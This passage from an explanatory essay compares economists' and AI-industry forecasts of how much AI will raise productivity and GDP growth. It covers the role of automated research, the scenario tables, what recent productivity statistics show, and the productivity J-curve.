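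In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range. More recently, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projected gains for 65 American industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year over the next decade, mostly through knowledge-intensive services.

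### Adding research to the calculation

The formula covers cheaper ways of doing existing work but leaves out the drugs, materials and machines that researchers might discover sooner with AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call their own median a lower bound because it doesn't include AI's potential to automate the production of ideas.

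To include research, a forecaster would need to know how much AI speeds up whole research projects, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how long discoveries take to reach ordinary businesses, all of which are uncertain. But the growth equation gives a rough idea of how much leaving research out could matter. The table assumes, as before, that technology would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year and that β is 3.

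| AI makes all research faster by | Extra productivity after ten years, if businesses use discoveries at once | The same, if discoveries take five years to reach businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 11% | 6.3% |

If businesses used discoveries immediately, making all research just 5% faster would add about as much productivity in ten years as Acemoglu's entire estimate. With a ten-year delay, it would add nothing within the period he covers. Leaving faster research out of his estimate is therefore defensible for slow fields such as drug development, but much less so for software.

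*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) does include research, but still finds that it adds less than 1% to output per worker by 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. In its model, AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so it raises research input only as much as it raises GDP. Even in the most extreme scenario, that increase is about 32% by 2030. A permanent increase of this size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but the stock rises by only 0.6% by 2030.

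The effect is small partly because four years is a short time. But the model also assumes that AI speeds up research no more than it speeds up everything else, which seems too cautious given the evidence from software, mathematics and Anthropic. It also assumes that new ideas don't make AI better at automating tasks. Korinek and colleagues accept that their estimate of the research effect is "likely a lower bound".

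### Forecasts of 2.4% to 100% a year

Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios for the United States and do not say how likely each one is. They assume GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI or hand over to it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
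| Total factor productivity, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes it profitable to invest in more equipment. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56% more capital than it would have had without AI. The scenarios cover only office and professional work, since Korinek and colleagues don't allow for rapid progress in robotics.

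The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) compares the extreme scenario of double-digit growth to the growth that turned China from a poor farming society into a high-technology economy over 25 years. By contrast, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. They suggest thinking about future income levels instead of growth rates. An economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

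Their doubts are not about AI itself, whose abilities they expect to keep exploding. They argue that double-digit growth would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI can make, instead of shifting to those it can't.
- Companies invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody buys it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
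- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Forecasts from people in the AI industry are much higher. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* says growth could reach 30% or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles, perhaps every year, in the 2030s.

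Much of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about research. Acemoglu gives research no role, and Korinek and colleagues let it grow only in line with GDP. Moll and Imas doubt that automated research will cause an explosion in technology soon enough. Growth of 30% or 100% a year is hard to explain unless AI takes over most research, including research on AI and robots, and each advance quickly speeds up the next.

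New ideas contribute almost nothing to the extreme scenario's 15.4% growth, but the scenario still depends on research, because someone has to build AI that can do half of the economy's tasks by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems" and faster adoption. The model takes the abilities of those systems as given instead of calculating how AI research produces them, so most of the effect of faster AI research is already in the first three rows of the table.

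Outside the AI industry, even people who expect a lot from AI research tend to forecast modest growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a survey of economists and AI experts, who thought that extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 would raise US growth to 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists thought AI had the most potential to raise growth through research. Some expected ageing populations, trade wars and other problems to offset part of the gain.

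In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) take another approach, working backwards from what AI companies are spending. If that spending is rational, AI should raise GDP by 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, according to the Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. The Windfall Trust considers the 5-point figure the most useful because the higher ones depend on further productivity booms. The companies could also be wrong about what their investments will earn.

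The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and one other person bet $240,000 that it won't. At these stakes, MacAskill's side can expect to make money if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so they need not think it likely.

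### What the productivity statistics show

American productivity growth has picked up. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson calculates that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate continued for ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate. Recent growth is still slower than the nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004.

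AI probably didn't start the increase, because spending on it was still small when growth picked up. Americans had also started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which could have raised productivity. But AI may be contributing now.

Syverson looked for signs of this by comparing industries. Those where more companies had adopted AI by 2025 tended to contribute more to the rise in productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Excluding retail, where productivity grew quickly despite little use of AI, makes the relationship more than twice as strong. Syverson warns against relying on that result, since dropping an inconvenient industry can make almost any pattern look stronger.

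US labour productivity grew 2% a year from 2017 to 2024, 1.2 percentage points faster than in 2012–2017. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) attribute half of that growth, and half of the acceleration, to software and software research. They see this as evidence that AI already affects the official statistics.

In Bontadini and colleagues' framework, software can raise productivity in two ways. Software makers can become more productive, which matters in proportion to the size of their industry, and other businesses can produce more per hour because they have more and better software. Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to raise growth sooner than steam power did because of the software industry's size. An industry whose productivity grows by 10% a year adds 0.4 points to national growth if it makes up 4% of the economy, but only 0.01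 points if it makes up 0.1%. Steam engine production took about a century to reach 4% of GDP, while software production is already about that size in some countries.

By contrast, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and two colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on U.S. productivity appears small so far. They think the recent productivity increase mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

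Both findings can be true because the two groups mean different things by AI. Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI, which most firms still use lightly or not at all. Bontadini and colleagues count all software, including payroll and video-call programs. They reason that developers increasingly make software by training it on data instead of writing every rule by hand, and that this approach advanced rapidly after 2017.

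Their figures are therefore better evidence about software than about AI. They imply that software added about 0.4 points a year to growth in 2012–2017 and 1 point in 2017–2024, about half of total growth in both periods. The figures don't separate out how much of the increase would have happened without machine learning. Bontadini and colleagues forecast that AI will add up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, and their forecast is less certain for the same reason.

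Data on individual companies come closer to measuring AI's own effect. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) summarises a study by Tania Babina and colleagues, who measured investment in AI by the share of a firm's workers in AI jobs. Between 2018 and 2024, total factor productivity grew 7.5 percentage points more, and sales per worker 6.2 points more, in firms where that share rose by one standard deviation more (roughly the typical difference between firms). That is about one extra point of productivity growth a year.

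According to Long, earlier trends in productivity, acquisitions and offshoring don't explain the result. But well-run firms may both hire AI specialists and find other ways to improve. Some of the extra sales may also have come from competitors, in which case the gains to the whole economy would be smaller. Most of the study period was before ChatGPT, so the study is better evidence about older kinds of machine learning than about language models.

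### Why gains take years to appear

Productivity statistics would show little effect so far even if AI were on course to transform the economy. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people use it for a tenth of that work. Combined with their assumptions about the gain on each task, these figures imply that AI had raised productivity by only about 0.25% to 0.4% in total by then. A gain that small would be hard to detect in national data, and their three scenarios barely diverge until after 2027.

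Research takes longer still to affect productivity, because a discovery must first become a product that businesses use. In medicine, testing and regulation cause most of the delay, so if AI helped a laboratory find a better molecule in 2026, patients might not get the drug until the late 2030s. Software can reach users within days, so AI's effect on software research should appear in the data first.

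**Investment** causes further delay. A battery company with a better design still has to build a factory, and its customers may wait until their current equipment wears out. Investment can also make early figures misleading. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it includes the huge sums companies spend on data centres before anyone becomes more productive. GDP can also understate AI's wider benefits, because companies often record the cost of training models or refining data as an ordinary expense instead of an investment.

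**Reorganisation** may take longest. Companies have to train staff, change who does what and design new procedures before they get the full benefit of AI. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs in Babina and colleagues' data involve building this kind of company-specific knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. When a new general-purpose technology arrives, measured productivity can fall below its true level and later rise above it, which economists call the productivity J-curve.

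Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units of output a year. For four years, five of them stop making the product and redesign the company's work around AI. The company now makes 95 units a year with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. But the redesign is valuable too. If the five employees had built a new office instead, accountants would have counted it as an investment and total output would still be 100.

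Once the redesign is finished, all 100 employees return to production and make 110 units, so measured productivity is 10% higher than at the start. Part of that gain is a return on the four years of work spent on the new system. If renting an equally valuable machine would cost three units a year, the true gain is only about 7%.

| | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|
| During the redesign | −5% | No change |
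| Afterwards | +10% | About +7% |

The same thing could happen in research. A drug company that asks its chemists to spend a year organising old test results for an AI system will probably find fewer new molecules that year. If the system works, the company may find more in later years, but the statistics won't show that those molecules came partly from the chemists' earlier work.

Syverson and two colleagues studied earlier technologies and found that official figures could understate productivity for well over a decade, by more than 10% in total. Syverson therefore thinks slow measured growth would not prove that AI has failed, even after companies have widely adopted it.

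However, people can also use the J-curve to excuse disappointing results, because productivity also falls at first at companies that spend money on useless AI projects. To tell useful investment from waste, economists would need to see whether productivity later rises faster at the companies that spent the most on reorganising. Babina and colleagues' results are an early sign that it might.
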